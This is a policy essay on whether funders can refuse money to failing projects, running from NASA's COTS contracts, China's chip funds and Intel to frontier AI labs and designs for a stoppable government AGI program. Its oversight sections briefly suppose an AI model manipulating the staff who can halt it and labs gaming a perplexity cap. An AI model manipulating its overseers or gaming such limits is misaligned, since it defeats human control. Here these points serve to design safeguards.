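In 2006 NASA began paying companies to develop spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. Many of its earlier development contracts had reimbursed a company's costs and added a fee, so the government paid for overruns. Under the new program, Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS), each company agreed to a list of milestones with a fixed payment for each. If a milestone cost more to reach than expected, the company paid the extra cost, and NASA paid nothing for milestones the company missed.

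NASA signed agreements with SpaceX and with Rocketplane Kistler, whose reusable rocket had been in development for more than a decade. SpaceNews reported that some of the milestones required the companies to raise private money by certain dates. Like Korea's exports, this test depended on outsiders. Investors risking their own money had a reason to be careful, whereas NASA's engineers might have been too hopeful about a rocket they wanted.

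Rocketplane Kistler planned to raise $416 million in three rounds, according to FlightGlobal, and got $40 million from its partners in the first. In May 2007 it missed its fourth milestone, completing the second round. NASA had already renegotiated that deadline once, according to Space.com's *Rocketplane Kistler Appeals NASA Decision to Terminate COTS Agreement*, and now offered more time. The company missed at least one more deadline it had set itself, and then missed a design review for its cargo module. NASA sent formal notice on September 7, according to Space.com's *NASA Gives Rocketplane Kistler Termination Notice*, and ended the agreement in October.

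NASA relaxed the condition twice before enforcing it, but it ended the agreement early, after paying the company only about $32 million, or 15 percent of the agreed total. It announced the termination on October 18 and, according to Satellite Today (2007), planned to open a new competition for the remaining $174.7 million four days later, giving bidders 30 days to respond. In February 2008 NASA chose Orbital Sciences as the replacement. SpaceX first delivered cargo to the station in 2012, and Orbital followed in 2013.

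NASA could refuse more easily because it had a second supplier. SpaceX had completed all six milestones due by then and earned $95 million of a possible $278 million, so NASA could drop Rocketplane Kistler and still expect a cargo service. Other companies also wanted the money and would have objected if NASA had left it with a firm that couldn't find investors. NASA had been in a much weaker position before the Columbia accident, when only the shuttle could carry the station's next American section.

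NASA later relaxed the fixed prices a little. Both remaining companies ran late, and NASA added new milestones to their agreements, which eventually brought each company $118 million more than it had first promised. The companies still had to reach the new milestones to get the money.

ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for high-risk energy research, applies a similar approach to much smaller projects. Its awards are typically a few million dollars, and its program directors can end a project that misses its technical milestones. Stopping one costs little and seldom attracts attention in Congress.

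### Wuhan Hongxin and China's chip funds

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC) also failed to raise the private money it had promised, but its public funder did not stop the project. The company planned to spend 128 billion yuan (about $18.5 billion) on advanced chip factories in two stages, according to Caixin Global (2021). Local authorities expected 50,000 jobs. The South China Morning Post reported from corporate records that the district government had put in 200 million yuan, while the company's private owner had paid none of the 1.8 billion it had committed, which was 90 percent of the promised starting capital.

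Construction began in early 2018 anyway, but stopped in late 2019 when a court suspended the company's right to use its land over a dispute with an engineering firm. The first effective refusal therefore came from a contractor's legal case, not from the funder. In July 2020 local officials announced that the project could not continue because it was so short of money, and the authorities later took it over. Fortune (2024) reported that HSMC closed in June 2021 without producing a single chip commercially, after three years of malpractice and fraud. By then it had used billions of yuan of public money, according to KrASIA's *Out of bargaining chips*.

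Fraud and poor screening explain part of this loss, since a careful official could have checked the owner's finances before construction began. But local officials also had reasons not to check carefully. The introduction to *Billion Dollar Heist*, Boyd's translation of a Chinese investigation of HSMC for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes how provincial governments compete for star projects because officials need results to win promotion. China had many possible funders, but competition among them helped the companies. It resembled the contest among American states for the Super Collider more than NASA's program, in which companies competed for one funder's money.

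The closure shows that a Chinese local government would not support a star project forever. But other companies may not have learned much from it. An investor quoted by KrASIA said that when local governments discover fraud, they absorb the losses "and stop talking about it."

The Chinese government set up a national fund in 2014 to invest in chip companies, and in 2022 anti-corruption investigators opened cases against several people connected with it, including its president, Ding Wenwu. Fortune reported that prosecutors had brought bribery charges in one of these cases in March 2024. Two months later the government launched a third phase of the fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), slightly more than the first two phases combined. The biggest change was that China's six largest state banks invested for the first time. The fund gained more money and more owners, but all of its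 main owners belonged to the state. The prosecutions may deter officials from taking bribes, but they don't stop an honest official from refinancing a failing company.

Some of the companies the fund backed now make chips on a large scale, so corruption does not prove that the fund failed. China also had a strong reason to spend more as the United States restricted its access to foreign chips and equipment, but the same reason makes it harder to refuse more money to a chipmaker that is behind schedule.

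### Intel

The U.S. government released Intel from its milestones in writing. In 2024 the Commerce Department had awarded the company nearly $7.9 billion to build and expand American factories, to be paid as the projects progressed. Intel had received $2.2 billion by August 2025. The government then agreed to pay the remaining $5.7 billion, plus $3.2 billion already awarded under Secure Enclave, a program to supply trusted chips to the Defense Department. In return it took about 10 percent of Intel's shares. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for August 27, a notice to investors, lists the conditions that remained in force.

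| Condition | After the deal |
|---|---|
| Projects must reach milestones before payment | Dropped |
| Intel shares cash flow above set thresholds with the government | Dropped |
| Workforce policies beyond what the law requires | Dropped |
| No grant money for dividends or share buybacks | Kept |
| Limits on selling control to certain foreign entities | Kept |
| Limits on expanding chipmaking in certain countries | Kept |

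Intel received the $5.7 billion at once, after certifying that it had spent at least $7.865 billion on the projects. Payment had come to depend on spending instead of results. Spending is a poor test for an organization with a soft budget constraint, because such an organization can usually meet it easily.

According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for August 22, the Commerce Department must normally vote its shares as Intel's board recommends, so the government did not get control of Intel in exchange. The department also received the right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business within five years. At the early November 2026 share price of $56.28, using that right would have earned the government about $8.7 billion at the expense of other shareholders. This penalizes Intel for leaving chip manufacturing but sets no penalty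 for poor manufacturing performance.

A senator complained in a letter to the commerce secretary that Intel was getting the money "with no meaningful strings attached" (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). But Intel may not have wanted this deal. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company not to treat the terms as a negotiation. According to its minutes, the board found the terms unattractive as first proposed. Intel's lawyers argue that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment.

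The government had already awarded Intel all of the $8.9 billion, so the deal was not a rescue with new money. But it softened Intel's milestones, because the government gave up its power to withhold payment if the factories were late.

Private investors in Intel's factories had kept that kind of power. The investment firm Apollo owned 49 percent of a plant in Ireland, under terms that made Intel liable for damages if construction ran late. At the end of 2025 Intel valued this liability at $755 million. Intel ended the liability in April 2026 by buying back Apollo's stake for $14.2 billion. Another investor, Brookfield, can claim damages if Intel runs two new factories in Arizona below a minimum level.

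The government also still requires Intel to earn its Secure Enclave payments. Intel puts shares for the program in escrow and releases them to the government as it earns the payments. By late June 2026, Intel had released about 16 million of 159 million shares. At the agreed $20 per share, that corresponds to roughly $315 million of the $3.2 billion. The government may have kept this condition because the Defense Department is the customer and needs the chips to work.

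Intel's business has improved since the deal. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) attributes the higher revenue to strong growth in the data center and AI business. Intel's closest equivalent to Korea's exports is probably its factories' sales to outside customers, which rose from $22 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $293 million a year later. But that was only about 5 percent of the factories' revenue, and the factories lost $2.1 billion in the quarter. Demand for AI servers would probably have helped Intel with or without milestones, so its recovery is little evidence of whether it was wise to drop them.

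The share price is an even less reliable guide. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*, calculated that the government's shares were worth about $61 billion in June 2026 and $24 billion on November 6. That drop does not show that the deal was much better policy in June. Owning the shares also makes a future refusal more expensive for the government. If it publicly denied Intel more support and the share price fell by $10, its holding would lose $4.3 billion on paper.

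Intel's other shareholders are now challenging the deal. One sued the company's chief executive and the commerce secretary in March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026) reported, and a federal judge is due to hear a shareholder case on December 10. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, which counted about 30 such deals by the administration, welcomed the litigation because Congress had not pushed back against them. But the shareholders object to the government taking shares for money it had already promised, and they have no obvious reason to ask a court to restore the milestones.

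### What an AGI program could copy

South Korea and NASA both relied on the judgment of outsiders who were spending their own money. An AGI program could do the same by selling access to its systems and seeing whether businesses with other choices paid full price. A secret program could not sell access this way, and a program whose government customers had no alternative would learn as little from its sales as a Hungarian ministry did from the profits of its own firms. Sales also measure usefulness rather than safety, and a dangerous system might sell well because its buyers would bear only part of any harm. At a safety checkpoint, the government could pay outside testers for each serious fault they found. If they found none, it would still have to decide whether the system was safe or the testers had missed something.

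The program could also support at least two laboratories, so that the government could refuse to fund one without giving up on AGI. Competition might tempt both to rush their safety work, but paying them the way NASA paid its suppliers would reduce that risk. NASA paid each company for reaching its own milestones, even if the other reached them first. An AGI program that gave all the money to the first laboratory to finish would lose this advantage.

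The government could make small early payments during the research stage, when a laboratory can test many ideas cheaply, but this becomes harder once the program needs huge data centers. A data center keeps more of its value than an abandoned accelerator tunnel, because other customers can rent its computers. A government that leased computing power in stages could stop with a smaller loss than one that built everything at the start. Leasing would help little at a safety gate for a finished system, because most of the money would already be spent.

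NASA owned no part of Rocketplane Kistler, so it had no stake to lose when the company failed to deliver. The government could be in the same position with an AGI program if it bought results from private laboratories, but not if it ran the laboratories itself. If it took shares in them, as some politicians have proposed, it would also have a stake to lose.

An urgent military purpose doesn't rule out strict conditions. South Korea feared an invasion, and if Amsden is right, its government still let some favored firms fail, perhaps because it needed industries that worked. But Park was an autocrat who did not need votes from the districts where those firms had factories. His government's control of the banks also left the state responsible for many of the drive's debts, and later governments were much less willing to let the borrowers fail.

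## Public and private funding of frontier AI in 2026

The United States has no government AGI program yet. Private companies build its most capable AI models, mostly with investors' money, while the Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, a national program that applies AI to science. A future AGI program might grow out of either the companies' work or the Genesis Mission. Congress has already refused part of what the White House requested for the Genesis Mission. It is harder to say who would refuse a private lab, because some of its investors have reasons to keep funding it and the government might be unwilling to let it close.

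### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, published as the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the program to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Its central task is to build a computing platform that connects federal scientific data with AI models, supercomputers and robotic laboratories. The energy secretary received a series of deadlines, which the order counts in days from its signing:

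| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 scientific challenges for the program |
| February 22, 2026 | Identify the computing resources available |
| March 24, 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more data |
| July 22, 2026 | Review which laboratories could run experiments under AI direction |
| August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
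| November 24, 2026, then yearly | Report to the president on progress |

The department could meet most of these deadlines by producing a list, a plan or a review. Only the August deadline called for a working system, and it applied only if money was available. There is no penalty for missing a deadline, and the secretary who runs the program also writes the annual report on it. The order requires cybersecurity and user vetting, but it includes no safety check that the program must pass before moving forward.

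The department has delivered some results. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026), the department's nuclear weapons agency, announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle it had developed with AI and 3D printing, and called it the first tangible demonstration of the platform. In July the department showed the platform itself at a summit in Washington. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026), the demonstration followed several delays and false starts, and some of the audience were disappointed that it was a recorded video. The platform gives researchers a single login for commercial AI models, laboratory data and simulation tools. The department could probably count either event as meeting the August deadline, because the order doesn't define what a first working version has to do.

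The department also announced 278 research projects at the summit. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. Selection did not guarantee funding, because the department could drop any project before signing an agreement. In October it added 12 larger projects worth $159 million and a few small ones, bringing the total to 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

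### Where the $5 billion comes from

The July summit also produced a much larger figure of more than $5 billion. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments from more than 15 federal agencies. These commitments include datasets and research facilities as well as awards, and the 278 projects account for only about $250 million of the total.

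Little of the $5 billion seems to be new money. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) points out that an executive order cannot itself provide funding or legal authority. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The Defense Department said it was on track to commit more than $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and planned over $1.3 billion after that, according to AIP.

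Companies also contribute, often in kind. Google, for example, pledged $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens (the units in which companies sell the use of their models). By November 2026, industry had promised a combined $2.5 billion, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). In-kind contributions make a program's cost harder to track. If a company later withdraws its free computing, Congress will have to pay for it or let projects stop.

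The program's director, Darío Gil, an under secretary of energy, told Wilkinson that a shortage of money was keeping the program from having as much impact as it should. He also wants a bipartisan law to make the program permanent, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Such a law could help the program outlast the president who created it, whether or not it was working. But Congress could also use the law to add the milestones that the executive order lacks.

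So far Congress has been cautious. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum technology to support the Genesis Mission, and both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft instead allows about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three existing offices. Congress had not agreed on a final figure by late November, so the department was operating at the previous year's funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11.

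Congress did refuse money here, but the refusal was easy because it only declined to expand a one-year-old program, whose existing projects kept running. It has not yet had to decide whether to rescue a program that has spent billions and missed its targets, which is when a soft budget constraint matters.

### The "Genesis tax"

Researchers worried from the start that the Genesis Mission would take money from other science. In late 2025, Cho quoted a longtime observer of the Energy Department in *Science*, who warned, "We can't abandon the rest of science." In June 2026, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, accused the department of imposing a "Genesis tax" on its other research. *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright denied the charge, arguing that AI tools help every field of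 science. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes a November interview in which Gil also rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds.

The budget gives Foster's charge some support. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by IFP, a think tank that favors the program, found that most of the program's early money came from the department's regular appropriations, including money for work that the Office of Science already funded. FedScoop reported in April that the administration had also proposed cutting that office's budget by 13 percent, to $7.1 billion, for fiscal year 2027. But Wright may be right that some of the money still reaches the same fields. For example, a physicist could lose a grant for an experiment and gain one for analyzing data with AI, which the two sides would describe differently.

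The dispute is uncomfortable for the department, but it probably makes the program's budget constraint harder, because scientists who think they are paying for the Genesis Mission have a reason to question its results. Physicists in other fields questioned the Super Collider in the same way.

However, they would need a result to question. The program's main goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. When Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked how the department would measure this, Wright suggested looking at the speed of drug discovery, or at getting the equivalent of $2 trillion a year of research for $1 trillion. Nobody can observe how much research a given sum would have bought without AI, so the department could defend almost any outcome. IFP notes that the Manhattan Project had one goal while the Genesis Mission has 26 energy challenges,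 and recommends choosing a few with measurable results. One of the 26 already has measurable targets, which are to build nuclear reactors twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half.

Choosing a few would disappoint the laboratories that work on the others. IFP expects some members of Congress to resist if their states lose out. The program therefore already has a mild form of the problem that Cohen and colleagues found in older technology projects, where spreading spending across many districts protected work that had gone badly.

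Independent review has also become weaker. The department replaced six scientific advisory committees with one, and Foster complained that it was announcing projects "without the independent set of eyes." GAO reported that the department's Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, which oversees large energy projects, lost 85 percent of its staff in 2025, including everyone who did independent assessments. The department can still stop funding projects, and it cancelled more than 300 clean-energy grants that year, but a court found that the cancellations had unlawfully targeted recipients in states led by Democrats. When a funder stops projects for reasons unrelated to their performance, as in Hungary, managers have little incentive to perform better.

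### Why it is not an AGI program

The executive order calls for AI models for particular scientific fields and for agents that test hypotheses and automate research. None of the challenges the White House announced in July is to build AGI. The department now calls its approach "Super Intelligence for science," but the October projects under this label include designing enzymes, mapping underground heat and running particle accelerators.

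The Genesis Mission is also much smaller than Apollo or the Manhattan Project, each of which took a share of the economy that would equal roughly $100 billion a year today. Its $5 billion, which includes non-cash contributions, is about a twentieth of one year of that spending. IFP puts industry's recent investment in new data centers at over $100 billion and doubts that the government can compete on computing power. The department instead gets access to leading models from the companies that make them, and has signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

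These differences limit what can be learned from the program about an AGI effort. If a model for designing enzymes fails, the department can drop it and keep the rest. Most of the projects pose less danger than an AGI would, though not all are harmless. One challenge is to speed up the design, testing and certification of weapon components, including nuclear ones, and certification is itself a safety check.

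Still, the Genesis Mission could become the foundation of an AGI program. It has a director, a platform, contracts with the leading labs and a rival to cite. Gil has pressed Congress about a shortage of government supercomputers for AI, and told Tech Policy Press that "the only thing we don't have a luxury on is time" (*Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). If Congress paid for more supercomputers, officials could later use them to train general models without asking Congress to approve a new program.

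### How hard is a private lab's budget constraint?

A private AI lab should face a harder budget constraint than a federal agency. It has to raise money from investors who can put it elsewhere, and it closes or finds a buyer if they stop funding it. A struggling lab with several investors may also have to persuade a new one who knows little about its work, which makes rescue unlikely in Dewatripont and Maskin's model.

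Some investors have more at stake than their shares. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in labs that rent computers from them. Suppose a cloud company earns $3 billion a year in profit from a lab that needs $2 billion to survive the year. The cloud company gains by paying, even if it expects never to get the $2 billion back. A private funder can impose a soft budget constraint for the same reason as a public one, because once the lab is in trouble, closure would cost the funder more than a rescue.

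The government might also guarantee AI labs' loans. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a *Wall Street Journal* event that a federal "backstop", meaning a government loan guarantee, could help the company finance its computer chips. Suppose a lab borrows $10 billion for a year, with a 10 percent chance that it will default and the lender will recover only half. The lender's expected loss is $500 million, so it will charge at least that much extra interest and examine the lab's plans closely. With a full guarantee, taxpayers bear the expected loss and the lender has little reason to examine those plans.

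David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the country had at least five major companies building frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. Friar withdrew the word "backstop," and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. But OpenAI had recently asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. Such a credit would lower costs for every company that builds an AI data center, but it would not by itself soften a budget constraint, because a company couldn't expect a larger credit for doing badly.

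As Sacks argued, other labs could replace one that failed, which is a good reason to believe the refusal if only one lab gets into trouble. NASA could likewise drop Rocketplane Kistler because it had another supplier. The argument is weaker if several labs fail at once. If five labs each had a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year for unrelated reasons, the chance of all five failing that year would be 1 in 100,000. If one shared cause could bring them all down, the chance might be as high as 1 in 10.

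On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 percent, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. Each of these problems would affect every lab. Falling stock prices make it more expensive for labs to raise money, which temporarily hardens their budget constraints. A deep enough fall would also create the conditions in which a government is most likely to rescue them.

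### Bailout, nationalization or a public share

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued that the government should nationalize AI labs that fail in the market, because the public would find them "too valuable to let die." In November 2026 Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, pledged that AI companies would get no bailout.

A government could bail out a bankrupt lab's work but not its investors by taking over the lab and paying shareholders little or nothing. Shareholders who expected this would still have a reason to watch costs, but the lab's managers and researchers would expect their projects to continue at public expense. The government would also have acquired an AGI program without deciding to start one, and the program's first budget would be rescue funding.

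Schiff's pledge has a commitment problem, because a senator can't bind Congress or stop a later Congress from appropriating money. More importantly, the government's interests could change by the time a lab failed. Suppose that keeping a large lab open would cost $50 billion, while closing it would cost the hospitals, banks and agencies that depend on its models $80 billion. A government that cared about its citizens would pay the $50 billion, even if it had sincerely promised not to. Investors can do this calculation in advance, so the promise would do little to discourage risky borrowing.

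The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are a precedent. Their securities stated that the U.S. government did not guarantee them, but many investors expected a rescue anyway. The government took control of both companies in September 2008, when letting them fail would have badly damaged the housing market. A pledge not to rescue AI labs would be more convincing if customers could move quickly from one lab's models to another's, since closing a lab would then do less harm.

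Other proposals would give the public a share in AI companies before any failed, so citizens would benefit if the companies became extremely profitable. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has objected to these proposals. Whatever their merits, public shares would give the government a financial reason to avoid any safety order that lowered a company's value, much as owning Intel shares already makes it costly for the government to refuse Intel.

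| Arrangement | Who bears the loss if a lab fails | What happens to the lab | Effect on a later safety refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescue | Shareholders and lenders | Closes or gets a new owner | The government has no money at stake |
| Loan guarantee | Shareholders and taxpayers | May still close | Refusal could trigger payments to lenders |
| Public share | Shareholders, including the public | Closes unless someone rescues it | Refusal lowers the value of public property |
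| Nationalization | Former shareholders, then taxpayers for any new losses | Continues under the state | The government would have to stop its own program |

### A refusal that lasted 19 days

The clearest example so far of the government refusing a frontier AI system came in June 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1. Lawfare also reported that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had set up a voluntary system for the government to examine top models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare concluded that the result was licensing in practice.

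The government overruled a leading American lab during a race with China that it had repeatedly said it wanted to win, so urgency and rivalry don't make refusal impossible. The decision lasted only nineteen days, which doesn't settle whether it was firm or soft. That might be long enough to fix a specific problem, or the government might have given in.

But the Commerce Department was judging a company's product. It had not chosen Anthropic's managers, paid for the models or promised Congress that they would work. Anthropic bore the lost sales, and customers could use other companies' models in the meantime. In a state program, officials who ordered a withdrawal would be admitting that their own government had built something unsafe. Regulators have also sometimes penalized public bodies less than private ones.

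Export controls would probably not fit a state program either. They restrict what foreigners can receive, so they are powerful against a company that sells to customers worldwide. A secret government program that kept its models at a few guarded sites would export nothing. Restraining it would require a control on training models or using them internally. The June order restricted neither, and Anthropic could keep developing its next models while the two models were unavailable.

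### The labs' own stopping rules

AI companies have set their own safety conditions for developing and releasing models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical," in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be good enough for the Critical level, so it committed to halting further development of any model that reached that level until it had.

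The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own safeguards if a less careful rival releases a comparably dangerous system. OpenAI must confirm the release, judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that OpenAI's caution prevents less harm once the same capability is available elsewhere. But the last condition ties OpenAI's minimum to its rival's behavior. On an imaginary ten-point scale of safeguards, a careful lab at 9 could drop to 5 if a rival was at 4.

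Anthropic went further in changing its rule. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it replaced this with a promise to delay development if it considered itself the leader in the AI race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

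This is a serious argument, and it resembles the case that Bush and Roosevelt accepted in 1942. But the rule is least likely to stop anyone in a close race. If two labs each suspect that the other is slightly ahead, neither meets the condition for waiting, even if both think the danger is high. A lab also has a commercial interest in how it answers both questions.

The companies apply these rules to themselves. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The leaders who decide must also raise money and ship products, so their position is much like that of NASA's booster manager, who could waive his own launch constraint. But the companies published their criteria in advance, so outsiders can notice when a company changes them. The Genesis Mission's executive order contains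 no comparable criteria.

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed to deal with the less careful rival by having labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. If every lab stops at the same limit, none loses its place by waiting. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

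OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of *N* words and assigns the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, ..., *p*ₙ to the words that actually come next. Its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × ... × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so labs would need approval to go below an agreed number. A number is harder to argue about than a definition of AGI, and a lab could check it at intervals during training, before it had spent most of the money.

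Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. This can make a model much better at writing software or planning without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A lab that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its model more powerful without breaking the agreement. The Hungarian firms that posted healthy profits after subsidies similarly met their target without serving its purpose.

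Even a better measure would need someone outside the labs to check it, and the limits would apply only to companies that accepted them. If the government started its own AGI program to stay ahead of China, it would have to decide whether to accept the same limits. If it refused, the private labs would have a new, very well-funded rival, and their own rules can allow them not to wait when a rival is less careful.

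## Designs for a government AGI program that can be stopped

AI labs can rewrite their own stopping rules, but Congress could put a government program's rules into law before work began. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, gives the most detailed design for this. The paper describes how to make such a program safer if the US government brings all AGI development under its direct control, but takes no position on whether it should.

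### Four checkpoints and a board

The design proposes checkpoints at four points in the development of each model:

| Checkpoint | What the program wants to do next |
|---|---|
| Before pre-training | Start the long first stage of training, which uses the most data |
| After pre-training | Start post-training, which improves the model at particular tasks and adds safety features |
| Before internal deployment | Let its own staff use the model, for example to speed up research |
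| Before each expansion of permissions | Give the model more data, computing power or access to other systems |

At each checkpoint, the technical team must present a safety case to a board, showing that the model poses less risk than the limit the board has set. Nuclear regulators similarly ask reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. The team might support its case with a thorough understanding of the model's internal workings or with a mathematical proof. It also needs a plan for emergencies that arise once staff are using the model. If nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case, the program has to wait. Shuttle managers reversed this burden of proof when they expected engineers to prove that Columbia was in danger.

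The board would consist of civilians with expertise in catastrophic AI risks, and Congress would give it binding authority. Passing a checkpoint would take a supermajority, while a simple majority could make decisions that are easy to reverse, such as approving a new test. Suppose a five-member board needs four votes to approve a model. If the evidence about an unsafe model is so unclear that each member is equally likely to vote either way, the model passes 19 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent under a simple majority. The stricter rule would also block more safe models, so it makes sense mainly where mistakes are hard to undo.

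Any technical employee could stop a training run immediately by contacting a designated senior colleague, who would carry out the order. This colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Extending the pause would require approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board.

Mistaken alarms would probably take up little training time. If 1,000 employees each raised one every 1,000 months on average, the program would have about one a month. If each alarm took six hours to resolve, the program would lose less than 1 percent of its training time. A more serious problem is that employees might be afraid to raise an alarm, a power NASA's staff had only on paper before the Columbia accident. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends stronger whistleblower protections and a dissent procedure in which someone else can speak for an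 employee who wants to stay anonymous.

Two other teams would check the program from inside. An audit team would look for broken rules and weaknesses in the safety methods. A risk team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint but would take no part in deciding how to respond. The navy's SUBSAFE program separates roles in a similar way. A separate office would track foreign AI programs, so that the people building AGI could not exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.

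Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that "pauses are likely to be necessary." She thinks the program should insist on a convincing safety case, but she also thinks developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write one. A program that followed the rules might then have to stop at the first checkpoint, where stopping is cheapest because the program hasn't yet paid for the training run. But a government that started the program to get AGI first may not tolerate a rule that its own experts expect to block it. It could keep the rule and accept weaker evidence, which would attract less attention than repealing the rule.

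### What happened to a similar board

The design bases the board's appointment process mainly on that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints its members, up to five, and the Senate confirms them. The department must respond to that board's recommendations but doesn't have to accept them. Hastings-Woodhouse would give the AGI board more power.

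A government can weaken a reviewer without abolishing it, as the nuclear board's recent history shows. The board lost its quorum on January 31, 2025, when its chair retired (DNFSB, 2025). By late October it had one member left (Nuclear News, *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*, 2025). The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the board would essentially be limited to nonbinding advice.

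The board has also had trouble getting information. In the summer of 2026, its chair told Congress that the board could not get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous work or operational databases (Neugeboren 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*). The law already required the Energy Department to give the board access to its nuclear facilities, so a legal right of access may not be enough for an AGI board either.

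The weapons sites kept operating because they did not need the board's approval, and they also kept operating when appropriations lapsed in the fall of 2025. DNFSB's *FY26 Shutdown Impact and Lessons Learned* (2026) says that the Energy Department furloughed most federal staff at its nuclear weapons agency, while contractors continued nuclear operations and the board continued its oversight. An AGI program that relied on contractors could likewise keep running while most of the federal officials responsible for them were furloughed.

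If the program needed a yes vote from the AGI board to continue, an inactive board would stop it. But the law would have to specify how to count the votes. If approval required two-thirds of the members then serving, a single remaining member could approve anything. If it required four votes on a five-seat board, a president who let the board shrink to three members would stop the program.

The president could probably still dismiss board members who voted no. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of independent executive agencies, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently, as the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*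 explains, but a board controlling a federal program would probably struggle to claim the same exception.

Even so, a supermajority rule would limit the damage. Suppose the president replaced two of the five members with people certain to approve the unsafe model in the earlier example. The model would then pass 50 percent of the time under the four-vote rule and 88 percent of the time under a simple majority.

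### Would one state program refuse better than several companies?

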